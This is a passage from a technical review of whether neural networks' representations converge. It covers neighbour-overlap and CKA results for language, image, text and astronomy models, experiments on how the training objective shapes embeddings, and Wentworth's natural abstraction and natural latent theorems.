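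In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try to explain when models of different languages should agree. They assume that every sentence has a hidden tree structure. The upper levels hold abstract content that all languages share, such as who did what to whom. The lower levels determine how a particular language expresses it.

The researchers test this idea with artificial languages. In the main experiments, each symbol expands into two symbols at the level below, following one of four rules. A single starting symbol therefore produces 16 tokens after four levels. Two languages share the rules for the upper levels but have different rules and symbols for the lower ones. To create a sentence and its translation, they generate the upper part once and complete it separately in each language.

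They then trained a separate transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, on each language. Although the two models had no training text in common, a sentence and its translation had similar neighbours in the models' middle layers. This is what one would expect from the best possible next-token predictor, which first converts tokens into abstract content and then converts that content into a particular token. The middle layers hold the most abstract information, which is what the languages have in common.

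Agreement weakened as more of the levels became specific to each language. It also depended on the amount of training data, because the networks learn the rules from the bottom up. Those with too little data learn only the levels that the languages do not share, so agreement does not appear. If natural languages work in a similar way, models of a distant pair have more levels to learn before they reach the shared ones, so an amount of text that is enough for a related pair may be too little for a distant one.

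Doshi and colleagues also distinguish similar geometry from shared coordinates. In models trained on both artificial languages, they fitted a simple test for an abstract symbol in one language and applied it to the other. The test transferred only if the training data included enough sentences that mixed the languages. Halving the share of mixed sentences doubled the training data needed. Without any mixed sentences, the languages had similar neighbours but the test did not transfer, even with more data. This fits the result for the Goldfish models, where one model's vectors had to be rotated before they were useful to another.

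Each layer of a language model carries forward information from the layer before it, including details specific to one language. The theory also predicts that the part of a layer's representation that a linear map cannot predict from the previous layer should be more similar across languages than the full representation. Doshi and colleagues confirmed this for most layers of Mistral 7B and OLMo 3 7B, using English with Romanian and Polish. This is good evidence that new abstract information appears in the middle of a network. But each model processed both of the languages being compared, so the result is not evidence about separately trained models.

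The experiments with separate models only partly fit the theory. In the Goldfish models, a rotation matched the most translations in the middle layers, as the theory suggests. But when Zhou and colleagues compared the English Goldfish model with Pythia, an English model of similar size from another group, CKA was lowest in the middle layers. The theory does not obviously explain this, since both models learned the same language.

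The artificial languages are also simpler than real ones in ways that favour agreement. Each group of symbols has only one source at the level above, so words with several meanings, like the Hungarian *hét* ("seven" or "week"), cannot arise. Both languages generate their abstract content from the same rules with the same probabilities, like two corpora whose subjects match perfectly. The theory therefore describes conditions under which agreement should appear, but not how much would remain if the subjects differed. Its main measures compare neighbours, so the agreement it predicts does not imply that a rotation will fit well.

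## Models of images and models of text

Comparing an image model with a language model is a harder test of convergence than comparing models of two languages, because images and text are different kinds of input and the models' training objectives usually differ too.

### The original experiment

Huh and colleagues compared language models from three families, BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA, with image models that shared one basic design but were trained on different tasks. These tasks were naming the object in a picture, filling in hidden patches, matching crops of the same picture (DINOv2), and matching pictures to captions (CLIP). The image models processed 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, and the language models processed the captions. The researchers computed the neighbour overlap with k = 10 for every pair of layers and kept the highest score.

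The best score, 0.16, means that on average 1.6 of a picture's ten nearest neighbours were also among the ten nearest neighbours of its caption. Unrelated models would share about 0.1 neighbours on average. Language models that were better at predicting web text agreed more with the image models, in a roughly linear relationship, and better image models agreed more with the language models. CLIP scored highest, but it learned from captions, so its score is weak evidence about whether separately trained models converge.

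On a collection of pictures with very detailed captions, agreement was also higher for the full captions than for summaries of them. This fits the idea that missing information limits the scores.

### Larger collections

Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections, of up to a million Wikipedia items and 15 million items from the web. The table gives their results for DINOv2 and an OpenLLaMA model, along with the chance level, which is roughly k/n for a collection of n items.

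| Items searched | k | Chance overlap | Measured overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.0098 | 0.135 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.00098 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 10 | 0.0000007 | 0.008 |
| 15 million | 1 | 0.00000007 | 0.001 |

With k = 10, the measured overlap rose from 14 to about 12,000 times the chance level as the collection grew, but the models came to disagree about more than 99 per cent of the neighbours. The comparison with chance establishes only that the models are related. If they had the same representation, they would agree on neighbours in a collection of any size.

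Comparing a fixed number of nearest neighbours, k, becomes a stricter test as the collection grows, because ten neighbours are the closest 1 per cent of 1,024 items but a tiny fraction of 15 million. For a photograph of a car, a small collection may contain only one other car, which will be the nearest neighbour in both models. An image model that matches the pose and a language model that matches the make can disagree only when the collection contains many cars.

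A stricter test could lower the score of any two models, so Koepke and colleagues also ran it on pairs within one modality, such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA, or DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder. These pairs still had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the large collections. Two sizes of one language model would be expected to agree, but DINOv2 and CLIP differ in both training data and objective, so their agreement is a fair comparison for the image-text pairs.

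When k was set to 1 per cent of the collection, the overlap between images and text stayed stable as the collection grew. In a collection of a million items, that means 10,000 neighbours, enough to cover a broad category such as vehicles. At that size, the trend with language ability disappeared at k = 10 and returned at k = 10,000. The original trend therefore seems to concern broad categories.

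The fall at small k persisted when the researchers reselected the best layers for each collection size, used larger or different models, or replaced the captions with generated descriptions of about 500 words. Results were similar for text paired with video and text paired with sound, in collections of up to 100,000 items.

### Missing information or different organisation

If image and language models differ only because captions leave out too much, longer captions should make them more alike. Koepke and colleagues tested this by generating captions of increasing length and comparing how all the distances were ordered in the two kinds of model. On the Wikipedia pictures, the rank correlation between image and language models rose from 0.48 to 0.64 and levelled off at about 250 words. Language models given the same captions had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 with one another.

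Missing information therefore explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it. One would expect the plateau if the two kinds of model organise the same information differently. But it is not conclusive evidence that they do, because even a long description omits most of a picture's texture and layout, and a captioning model may keep omitting the same things however much it writes.

The researchers also used ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, to find where the models disagree. The table gives the agreement between image models and language models as a percentage of the agreement between image models.

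| What they compared | Percentage |
|---|---|
| CKA | 83–92 |
| Order of all distances | 51–58 |
| Order of distances within each class | 77–85 |

CKA depends mostly on the few directions in which embeddings vary most. When the researchers kept only each model's three main directions, the rank correlation was 0.75, and restoring the others lowered it to 0.55. Those other directions were similar across two image models and across two language models, so they were not noise.

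Koepke and colleagues conclude that the modalities share categories but arrange the detail within them differently. The figures support the first claim better than the second. Agreement within classes reached 77 to 85 per cent of the image models' level, and agreement on the average positions of the classes was no better, at about 84 per cent (0.79 against 0.94). The much lower figure for all distances suggests that many disagreements concern the distances between individual pictures from different classes. For example, a shared background might bring a dog and a bicycle closer together in an image model than in a language model.

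### Many captions for one picture

In the original test, every picture had exactly one caption. Koepke and colleagues used one dataset with 11 generated captions for each picture and another with 12 generated pictures for each caption. The neighbour overlap fell as they added more captions per picture or more pictures per caption.

This drop in overlap is weak evidence that the models differ. When a picture has 11 captions, each caption's nearest neighbours are likely to be the other ten, while the picture's nearest neighbours are still different pictures. The overlap would therefore fall even if both models placed exactly the same scenes close together. A modified measure that counts everything within a fixed radius and merges items from the same source stayed stable, so Koepke and colleagues attribute the fall to a flaw in the usual measure. The one-to-one pairing made the original scores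 higher than they would be on ordinary data, but the decline doesn't show how similar the representations are.

### Newer language models

Huh and colleagues predicted that agreement would keep growing as language models improved. Koepke and colleagues extended the comparison to 55 language models and checked whether the newer, stronger ones fell on the line fitted to the original set. They measured the fit by R², which is 1 if the line predicts the new models perfectly, 0 if it does no better than predicting their average every time, and negative if it does worse.

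On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, R² ranged from −1.75 to −0.58, because the newer models' agreement with DINOv2 had levelled off. On two measures closer to ordinary text prediction, R² was 0.30 and 0.49, so the trend partly continued there. Whether agreement still grows with ability therefore depends on how one measures ability. The researchers also used the same four sizes of DINOv2 throughout. The Platonic hypothesis predicts convergence when both models improve, and keeping the image models fixed could limit the agreement score.

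### A theorem with conditions

In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) ask when representations must converge. Their theorem is about joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), networks that learn to give similar embeddings to related inputs, such as two crops of one photograph. These related inputs are called a positive pair. Another term in the training objective prevents the network from giving every input the same embedding.

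The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states. Each modality m turns a state z into an observation gₘ(z), and different states never produce the same observation. Positive pairs show two states z and z′ drawn from a distribution π. The network f for modality m minimises

E[ℓ(f(gₘ(z)), f(gₘ(z′)))] + Ω(f),

where ℓ measures how far apart the two embeddings are and Ω prevents the collapse. Rotating all the embeddings changes neither term.

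Let h(z) = f(gₘ(z)) be the embedding of state z. Since gₘ never merges two states, the network can give each state any embedding, and the objective depends only on h and π. If π is the same for images and text, both optimization problems have the same solutions. If the solution is also unique up to a rotation or reflection, the embeddings from the trained image and text networks can differ only by a rotation or reflection.

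A world with four equally common states, a dog, a puppy, a bus and a taxi, shows why the uniqueness condition matters. A positive pair shows the same state twice with probability 0.5, the two animals or the two vehicles together with probability 0.3, and an animal with a vehicle with probability 0.2, split equally between the two possible partners. Suppose ℓ is the squared distance, and the embeddings must have mean 0, variance 1 in every direction and no correlation between coordinates. With one dimension, the best solution puts both animals at 1 and both vehicles at −1, or the reverse, so an image model and a text model agree up to a reflection. With two dimensions, the second dimension can separate either the dog from the puppy or the bus from the taxi, and both solutions are equally good. If the image model learns one and the text model learns the other, no rotation can align their embeddings.

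Balestriero and LeCun also bound the mismatch when the positive pairs differ between modalities. Let K₁ and K₂ be tables with the entries π(z, z′)/√(p(z)p(z′)) for each modality, where p(z) is how common a state is. After the best rotation, the root-mean-square distance between matching embeddings is at most

(2√2/δ) ‖K₁ − K₂‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries and δ is the gap between the last eigenvalue of K₂ that the embedding uses and the next one. Similar pairs therefore lead to similar embeddings, unless δ is small. In the two-dimensional example δ is 0, and the bound guarantees nothing.

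### Which conditions real data break

Real images and texts break several of these conditions:

- One caption can fit many scenes, so text merges states that pictures keep apart.
- People photograph some things often and write about others, so the states are not equally common in both modalities.
- The positive pairs differ. DINOv2 learns from crops of one photograph, while a language model in effect pairs the beginning of a text with its next word.
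- Training uses limited data and does not reach the exact optimum.

Two crops of a photograph share its lighting and viewpoint, which no caption determines. Balestriero and LeCun prove that if a network uses r of its dimensions for such details, its average squared mismatch with any model of another modality is at least 2r. Two k-dimensional embeddings with nothing in common would have a mismatch of 2k.

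The best solutions to next-word prediction are unique at most up to an invertible linear map, which can stretch the space, as with skip-gram. So even in the idealised world, the theorem does not guarantee that a rotation will align a language model with anything. The researchers prove uniqueness for the constraint in the example above, but their own experiments use a related training objective that the proof does not cover.

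### What the choice of pairs changes

The experiments test a looser prediction, that text models will agree better with image models if each positive pair used to train the text models consists of two descriptions of the same picture. Balestriero and LeCun trained the same kind of text network in three ways on the same texts and compared each with DINOv2. The table gives the neighbour overlap at k = 10. The small models learned from Flickr captions, and the large ones from texts that accompany 940 million web images.

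| Training of the text model | Small, 1,000 Flickr pairs | Large, 1,024 Wikipedia pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more descriptions of one picture | 0.232 | 0.184 |
| Altered copies of one description | 0.132 | 0.088 |
| Next-word prediction | 0.122 | 0.111 |

The Wikipedia pairs come from the benchmark of Huh and colleagues. The large model trained with matching descriptions scored higher on them than the 0.154 of Qwen2.5-72B, a language model with over 600 times as many parameters. This is good evidence that the relation between training examples can matter more for agreement than model size does.

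This result is weaker evidence that text alone leads to the same representation as images, because grouping descriptions by picture requires information about the pictures. For the web images, a captioning model wrote two of the three texts, and it processes images with CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text. With paraphrases made from the text alone, the overlap was 0.060, compared with 0.107 for the generated captions. This reliance on image information does not affect the differences between the three rows, because all three models were given the same texts.

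The match is also far from the theorem's ideal. After the best rotation, the average cosine between a Flickr picture and its caption was only about 0.3. The tests used between 1,000 and 5,000 items, which is too few to address the objection that agreement disappears in denser collections.

### Matching without pairs

If images and text share enough geometry, it should be possible to align them without any known matches, as researchers do with two languages. *It's a (Blind) Match!* (Schnaus et al., 2025) made the first systematic attempt and matched small numbers of image classes to their names.

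In *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus and colleagues moved to matching individual pictures and captions. Isola is a co-author, and the paper is close to a reply to Koepke and colleagues from the Platonic side. Schnaus and colleagues accept that the extent of convergence is unclear and that the agreement between modalities is mostly coarse, then ask how much one can do with coarse agreement. Like mini-vec2vec, their method gets its first guess by matching clusters of embeddings. It then alternates between matching individual items and fitting an orthogonal map.

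This method ranked about 15 per cent of the candidates ahead of the true partner, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The resulting maps assigned pictures to the correct class, out of ten, 47 per cent of the time on average. When the pictures and captions came from different datasets, the share of candidates ranked ahead of the true partner rose to 24 per cent. Most of the alignment therefore did not depend on the pictures and captions coming from the same dataset, though both datasets describe everyday scenes.

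Much of the remaining error came from the search. Yin and colleagues reduced the share of captions ranked ahead of the true one from 14.6 to 1.0 per cent by combining several models of each modality before searching. This made the search easier because the combined spaces were more alike, with a CKA of 0.73 compared with 0.48 to 0.68 for single pairs. But the final maps connect the original models, so a good map existed for every pair. Even at 1 per cent, about 400 of the 40,504 test captions rank ahead of the right one.

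The training objective also affects these searches. Balestriero and LeCun applied the clustering method to their large text models. For those trained with matching descriptions, 1.8 per cent of the candidates ranked ahead of the true partner, the same as for Qwen3-8B, a much larger language model. For those trained with next-word prediction on the same texts, the figure was 28.7 per cent, and half of the runs failed. On the smaller Flickr collection, the model trained with matching descriptions found the exact caption for 16 per cent of 1,000 pictures, although this varied widely between runs. No other text model they tried there exceeded 0.3 per cent.

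*Representation Alignment from a Few Paired Data via Distilled Optimal Transport* (2026) reports that three unpaired methods did no better than chance on Flickr, and concludes that the geometries of image and text models are not yet close enough. That conclusion goes too far, because where unpaired methods have succeeded, as with English and Chinese, they depended on a good starting point. The paper also measures only how often the right caption ranks among the top few. A map that ranked 15 per cent of the captions above the right one would score close to zero on this measure, even if it placed most pictures in the right category.

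### Galaxies through different instruments

Convergence can also be tested in astronomy, where different instruments observe the same galaxies, so there is less room for dispute about what the inputs have in common. Galaxies also have physical properties that a good representation should capture. The first version of *The Platonic Universe* (2025), by Duraphe, Smith and colleagues, paired optical images from the Subaru telescope with other ground-based images, infrared images from the James Webb Space Telescope, and spectra, which record how bright a galaxy is at each wavelength. Neighbour overlap generally rose with model size.

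In a later version of *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues tested eleven families of models. Models whose embeddings predicted physical properties better also had higher neighbour overlap, but not higher CKA. This held even between images and spectra. Gröger and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which models share neighbours but not distances.

*Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues, 2026) examined every layer of 36 models. In all 139 comparisons, neighbour overlap exceeded chance somewhere in the network. But larger models did not agree more once the researchers accounted for embedding width, survey and type of architecture, which casts doubt on the earlier trend. Most of these comparisons used a single model to process both sets of images, so they varied the input, not the training. Only the comparisons with spectra involved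 separately trained models.

The researchers then tested whether a linear formula for predicting redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light by the expansion of the universe, transfers from one instrument to another. They fitted the formula to the embeddings of one survey and applied it unchanged to the other. The average R² was 0.50 within a survey. Across surveys, R² was negative for every model, with a median of −1.43, so guessing the average redshift for every galaxy would have been more accurate.

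This is strong evidence against shared coordinates but weaker evidence against shared geometry, because the researchers did not first rotate one set of embeddings onto the other. Word vectors would also fail this test without a rotation. The researchers also removed the linear effects of brightness, colour and redshift from the embeddings. Most of the neighbour overlap remained, so the agreement between the models must come largely from other features of the galaxies.

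## Models trained on similar data with different objectives

Two models can fail to align even when their language and subject matter are the same, because the training objective also shapes the embedding space. Unpaired dictionary induction normally works well between English and Spanish. But when Søgaard and colleagues kept the English skip-gram vectors and trained the Spanish ones with continuous bag-of-words (CBOW), using fastText for both, P@1 fell from 81.89 per cent to 0.00 per cent.

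Changing other Spanish settings hardly mattered. The table gives P@1 in per cent, with the English vectors unchanged.

| Change to the Spanish settings | Spanish skip-gram | Spanish CBOW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.89 | 0.00 |
| Ten neighbours on each side, not two | 81.28 | 0.07 |
| Letter strings of 2–7 letters, not 3–6 | 80.74 | 0.00 |
| Both changes | 80.15 | 0.13 |

The similarities between CBOW vectors correlated at about 0.7 with people's ratings of how similar Spanish words are, a result comparable to skip-gram's, so poor Spanish vectors do not explain the zeros.

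### How skip-gram and CBOW differ

Skip-gram uses the centre word's vector to predict each neighbour separately. CBOW averages the neighbours' vectors and predicts the centre word from the average. For the neighbours c₁, …, cₘ, the probability of the centre word w is

p(w | c₁, …, cₘ) = exp(u(w)·v̄) / Σ exp(u(w′)·v̄), with v̄ = (v(c₁) + … + v(cₘ)) / m.

Both methods keep the v vectors as the embeddings. A word's skip-gram embedding therefore comes from its role as a centre word, and its CBOW embedding from its role as a neighbour.

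Skip-gram and CBOW can learn different angles between the same words from the same text. In the phrase "the dog barked loudly", skip-gram uses the vector for *barked* to predict *dog* and *loudly* separately, so each inner product tends to reflect how often those two words occur together. CBOW predicts *barked* from *the*, *dog* and *loudly* jointly. Only the average of their three inner products with *barked* has to be high, so no single inner product has to match how often two words occur together.

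### Aligning English with English

Hartmann, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2018), in *Why is unsupervised alignment of English embeddings from different algorithms so hard?*, removed the difference in language. They trained vectors on two separate samples of the English Wikipedia, each with more than 400 million words, using five algorithms: CBOW, fastText, another version of skip-gram, GloVe (which fits vectors to co-occurrence counts), and direct factorisation of a table of pointwise mutual information (PMI). They then tried to map each word's vector in one set to the same word's vector in another, using either the adversarial method with no known pairs or Procrustes analysis with 5,000 known pairs. The table gives P@1 in per cent.

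| Algorithms | Training text | No known pairs | 5,000 known pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Different samples | 99.2–99.7 | not reported |
| Different (ten pairings) | Same sample | 0.0 in every case | 96.7–99.9 |

Unpaired alignment worked across different samples of text when the algorithm was the same, but failed across different algorithms even when the text was identical. A good map existed in all ten cases, so a seed dictionary would probably have made it possible to align the Spanish CBOW vectors too.

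The failure is most surprising for the factorised table and the alternative version of skip-gram, because skip-gram implicitly factorises a closely related table and the researchers gave both algorithms the same window and vocabulary settings. Unpaired alignment still scored zero, and seeded alignment scored 96.7 per cent, the lowest of the ten seeded scores.

Hartmann and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations by showing that rescaling the vectors to equal length and centring them did not help. They suggest that the search gets stuck at a local optimum, since the discriminator soon learned to separate the two sets of vectors and the map never recovered.

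Another possibility is that the correct rotation does not make the two clouds of points overlap. GloVe places rare words opposite the average vector, whereas word frequency has little effect on the alternative skip-gram vectors. A discriminator could use this difference to tell the two clouds apart under any rotation, so the correct rotation might do no better than a wrong one. Procrustes analysis avoids this problem because it compares matched words rather than whole clouds. Unpaired methods that match similarity profiles might also do better, but the study tested only the adversarial method.

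These comparisons do not completely isolate the objective, because the algorithms' window sizes also varied, from 2 to 15 words. The Spanish experiment changed only the objective. Together, the two studies are strong evidence that an unpaired score of zero can occur without any difference in language, subject matter or the quality of the vectors.

### Image models trained on the same photographs

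Luthra, Mishra and Galanti (2025) made a similarly controlled comparison of image models in *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*. They trained networks of the same design on the same images, with the same starting weights and batches, and varied only the objective. The contrastive objective, which uses no labels, pulls together the representations of two altered copies of an image and pushes them away from those of every other image in the batch.

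The other three objectives use class labels. The table shows results on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. Probe accuracy is the percentage of test images that a linear classifier labels correctly from the finished embeddings.

| Objective | CKA with the contrastive model | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 1 | 44.6 |
| Contrastive, but without pushing apart images of one class | 0.87 | 45.8 |
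| Pull all images of one class together | 0.043 | 48.7 |
| Predict the class | in between | 52.6 |

The value of 0.87 is unsurprising because only about 5 of the 1,024 images in a batch belong to any one class, so leaving those images out changes the objective very little. However, the two models became less alike when training continued far beyond 1,000 passes through the data.

Pulling each class together changes the geometry far more because it shrinks the distances between images of the same class, whereas the contrastive objective spreads those images out. Although the CKA is close to zero, the two models' probe accuracies differ by only about four points, so the probes can recover class information about equally well from both sets of embeddings. The probes do not test whether the embeddings keep other details, such as a dog's pose.

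Comparing only the final layers of networks may exaggerate the effect of the objective. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* describes a 2021 study in which networks trained with and without labels were very similar in their middle layers but diverged in their final ones. The final layers of networks trained with labels emphasised classes, while those of networks trained without labels emphasised what stays the same when an image is altered.

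### Sixty-four published image models

In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2024) compared a wider range of models. Of the 64 they tested, 30 learned from class labels, 20 were self-supervised (trained on images without labels), and 14 learned to match images with text. The researchers calculated CKA for every pair of models on each of 23 datasets, which included flowers, satellite images and medical scans. They then tested whether the pairs most alike on one dataset were also most alike on another.

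The correlation between datasets averaged 0.756, so the pattern was fairly stable. It was most stable for self-supervised models and least stable between models trained on labels and models trained on text. The image-text models were the most similar to one another. Architecture and model size had less influence than the objective.

However, the training data also differed. None of the image-text models had trained on ImageNet, and only image-text models had trained on the largest collections. Ciernik and colleagues repeated the analysis with six models chosen to balance architecture and size, and the main pattern held, but the training data still differed. Their results are therefore weaker evidence about the effect of the objective alone than the experiment by Luthra and colleagues.

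They also found that accurate models do not always represent data similarly. On ImageNet, many pairs of accurate models had low CKA. On single-subject datasets, such as flowers or pets, accurate models tended to be similar. The researchers suggest that varied photographs offer more cues, such as backgrounds, and therefore more ways to classify them well. These results weaken the inference that models must converge as they become more capable.

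### A stretch that more data cannot remove

Even two runs with the same objective can produce different distances between embeddings. Shi and colleagues prove this for a linear autoencoder, which compresses an input x into a shorter embedding Ex and is trained to make the reconstruction WEx as close to x as possible. Doubling the first coordinate of every embedding and halving the matching column of W changes the distances between embeddings but leaves the reconstruction the same.

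Doubling the first coordinate of every embedding changes the distances between them. Suppose three embeddings lie at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). The nearest neighbour of the first is the second, at distance 1. After the doubling, the second is at distance 2, so the third, at distance 1.5, becomes the nearest. Both arrangements score equally well on the objective.

The starting weights determine which of these solutions a run reaches. If training follows the gradient in very small steps, EEᵀ − WᵀW never changes. If a run stretches one direction by a factor s, relative to a solution that balances E and W, the preserved quantity along that direction is s² − 1/s². A random start that sets this quantity to 1.5 gives s² = 2, and one that sets it to −1.5 gives s² = 0.5. Squared distances along that direction then differ fourfold between the two runs, and more data cannot correct the difference.

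Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removes the ambiguity. The penalty is proportional to s² + 1/s², which is smallest when s = 1. Requiring W to be the transpose of E has the same effect. The remaining freedom is a rotation, which preserves distances.

Experiments with this model confirmed the main predictions. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, none of the 48 pairs of runs at any finite sample size passed the tests for matching neighbours, distances or CKA. With weight decay, agreement was reliable from about 4,000 examples. Under every training procedure, however, the runs came to agree on which features a linear formula could extract from the embeddings.

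Larger networks only partly follow the theorem. When Shi and colleagues trained image classifiers on 250,000 pictures, the embeddings shared neighbours in all 96 pairs of runs even without weight decay, contrary to their prediction.

### The same order but different distances

Shi and colleagues' other theorem concerns two contrastive objectives, InfoNCE and the spectral contrastive loss. In an idealised world, both learn from how much more often two inputs form a positive pair than chance would predict. The inner products that InfoNCE learns reflect the logarithm of this ratio, while those from the spectral loss reflect the ratio itself. After rescaling all embeddings to length 1, a squared distance D under InfoNCE becomes

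2(1 − exp(−D / 2t))

under the spectral loss, where t is a constant that sets how sharply the chance of forming a pair depends on similarity. With t = 0.5, the squared distances 0.5, 1 and 2 become about 0.79, 1.26 and 1.73. Their order is the same, so with enough data both models agree on every input's neighbours. But the longer distances shrink relative to the shorter ones, so CKA stays below 1 and no rotation aligns the spaces exactly.

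Two models can need an enormous amount of data before they order distances the same way. In simulations of this world, none of 96 pairs of models ordered all the distances among eight inputs identically when trained on up to 268 million examples, but 94 of the pairs did when trained on 17 billion.

The theorem did not describe trained image networks well. With 500,000 images, the two networks in each of the 64 pairs differed even in which images were neighbours. The best curve that preserved the order of distances removed only about 15 per cent of the mismatch left by a straight-line fit. The two objectives therefore changed more than the scale of the distances.

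### Training on several tasks

If a single task leaves many arrangements open, training on several tasks might narrow the choice. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested this with an artificial world made up of the coordinates of 5,075 cities. Models trained on different geometric tasks about these cities developed different geometries. Models that each learned several tasks developed more similar geometries, even when they had no task in common.

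This is controlled evidence for the multitask scaling hypothesis. But every model learned by predicting the next item in a sequence, so the tasks changed the training data and not the form of the objective. Some tasks also had the opposite effect later, when Park trained the models further to introduce new cities. These tasks prevented the models from fitting the new cities into the existing geometry, even though the models had already learned all seven tasks.

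The training objective can also affect how much data models need to reach agreement. Balestriero and LeCun trained text models on one corpus and found that those trained to match descriptions of the same picture needed 42 times fewer samples to reach a given level of agreement with an image model than those trained to predict the next word.

### Content or layout

Comparing a rotation with a linear map that can also stretch and skew the space can help separate content from layout. If objectives affect only the layout, the more flexible map should remove most of the difference between models. In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) applied both to 35 image models, all trained on the same ImageNet collection. They grouped the models into families by architecture and type of training, then calculated,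 for each measure, by how many standard deviations the average similarity within families exceeded the average between families.

| Measure | Separation between families |
|---|---|
| Correlation of dissimilarities | 3.95 |
| CKA | 3.91 |
| Fit of the best rotation | 2.96 |
| Fit of the best linear map | 2.09 |

Wu and colleagues suggest that models may share linearly recoverable information more widely than geometry. The last two rows give the fairest comparison, because the researchers scored both maps the same way on held-out images. The drop from 2.96 to 2.09 supports the suggestion, but it is modest. CKA and the best rotation give different results even though both ignore rotations, so part of the variation in the table comes from how each score is calculated.

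The families remain distinguishable even with a linear map, which suggests that they differ in more than rotation, stretching and skewing. Architecture could account for some of this, but the type of training probably contributed too, because most self-supervised models grouped together across different architectures when the researchers combined all the measures.

The training objective seems to change mainly the layout of word vectors. All five algorithms learn from which words occur near each other, and a rotation fitted to known pairs recovers nearly every word. Image objectives can differ more deeply because some reward a network for discarding details that others require it to keep, and a rotation cannot restore those details.

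## What the failures imply for natural abstractions

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world supports certain low-dimensional summaries that many different learners will come to use. John Wentworth proposed it as part of his work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people want. Failures to translate between languages' embedding spaces seem to count against the hypothesis, but how much they count depends on what it predicts about those spaces.

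### Wentworth's three claims

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) gives the example of balls bouncing around in a box without losing energy. Chaos soon makes their exact positions and velocities unpredictable, but the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same. Predicting the box's later behaviour requires only those three numbers. Similarly, a gear has a vast number of atoms, but only its angle of rotation matters to the rest of the gearbox.

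He divides the hypothesis into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system contains everything that is relevant far away.
- Human compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of learners use approximately the same summaries.

Comparing embedding spaces mainly tests convergence. Wentworth proposed testing abstractability by simulating physical systems in detail and measuring how much information about one part reaches distant parts. Word vectors are also a poor test of human compatibility, because every vector stands for a human word from the start.

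Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, split convergence into four narrower claims. First, most learners use some subset of the same fairly small set of abstractions. Second, the set is roughly discrete, so it may include a gear's speed and its temperature but not every weighted sum of the two. Third, a sufficiently general learner can learn any abstraction in the set once its environment makes that abstraction relevant. Fourth, both people and machine learning models use abstractions from this set.

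Two learners can therefore have different concepts without contradicting the hypothesis. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but can learn the concept from a few examples. But if abstractions are discrete, two people should not have intuitive notions of snow that are arbitrarily close but different, as Wentworth describes in a comment under *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. One person may distinguish more kinds of snow than another, but each kind should be unambiguous.

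Chan, Lang and Jenner pointed out that no theorem yet implied that learners would converge on such abstractions, and Wentworth largely agreed.

### When one learner's concept must translate into another's

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a more limited result about translation. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each model explains the observations with a latent, a variable that is part of the model but not of the data. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions. Mediation requires Λ to account for everything that connects the observations, so that they are independent once Λ is known:

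P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

Redundancy requires that either observation alone is enough to work out Λ:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. One can measure it in any sizeable region, and once it is known, the detailed motion of the molecules in one region gives almost no information about those in a distant region.

For a simpler example, suppose two cameras stand at opposite ends of a field and each take a picture every day. Snow covers the whole field on half the days. A bird may appear in either picture, independently of the snow and of the other picture. If Alice's latent is whether there is snow, it is natural, because both pictures show the snow and have nothing else in common.

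Bob may use any latent that satisfies mediation, such as the entire left-hand picture, including the bird. The theorem guarantees only that Bob's latent determines Alice's, and Alice can't work out from the snow whether Bob's picture has a bird in it. If Bob's latent were natural too, each would determine the other.

The guarantee holds for every latent Bob might choose. Let q be the probability of snow given one value of his latent. The pictures are independent given that value, so the probability that the left one shows snow and the right one shows bare ground is q(1 − q). The two pictures never disagree about snow, so this probability must be 0, and q must be either 0 or 1. Every value of Bob's latent therefore determines whether there is snow.

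Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob might use the whole left-hand picture as his latent, or the whole right-hand one, so a latent that Alice can always recover from Bob's must be recoverable from each picture alone. This is the redundancy condition.

The conditions rarely hold exactly, so the theorem has an approximate version that measures errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. In an example from the paper, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, records whether heads or tails came up more often, and repeats the experiment. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result. From this, the theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

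None of this establishes that learners will use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell give only informal reasons to expect it, for instance that a learner with limited capacity benefits from storing the smallest variable that connects two observations. A failed translation could therefore be evidence that the learners' latents are not natural, or that one of the theorem's premises doesn't hold, but it can't refute the theorem.

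### When the data or the senses differ

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the observations. If Bob's cameras are on a tropical island, snow never appears and his two pictures are independent. He needs no latent to explain them, so Alice can't recover the concept of snow from his model. Wentworth accepts such cases and gives the example of a prehistoric tribe near the equator that never uses the concept.

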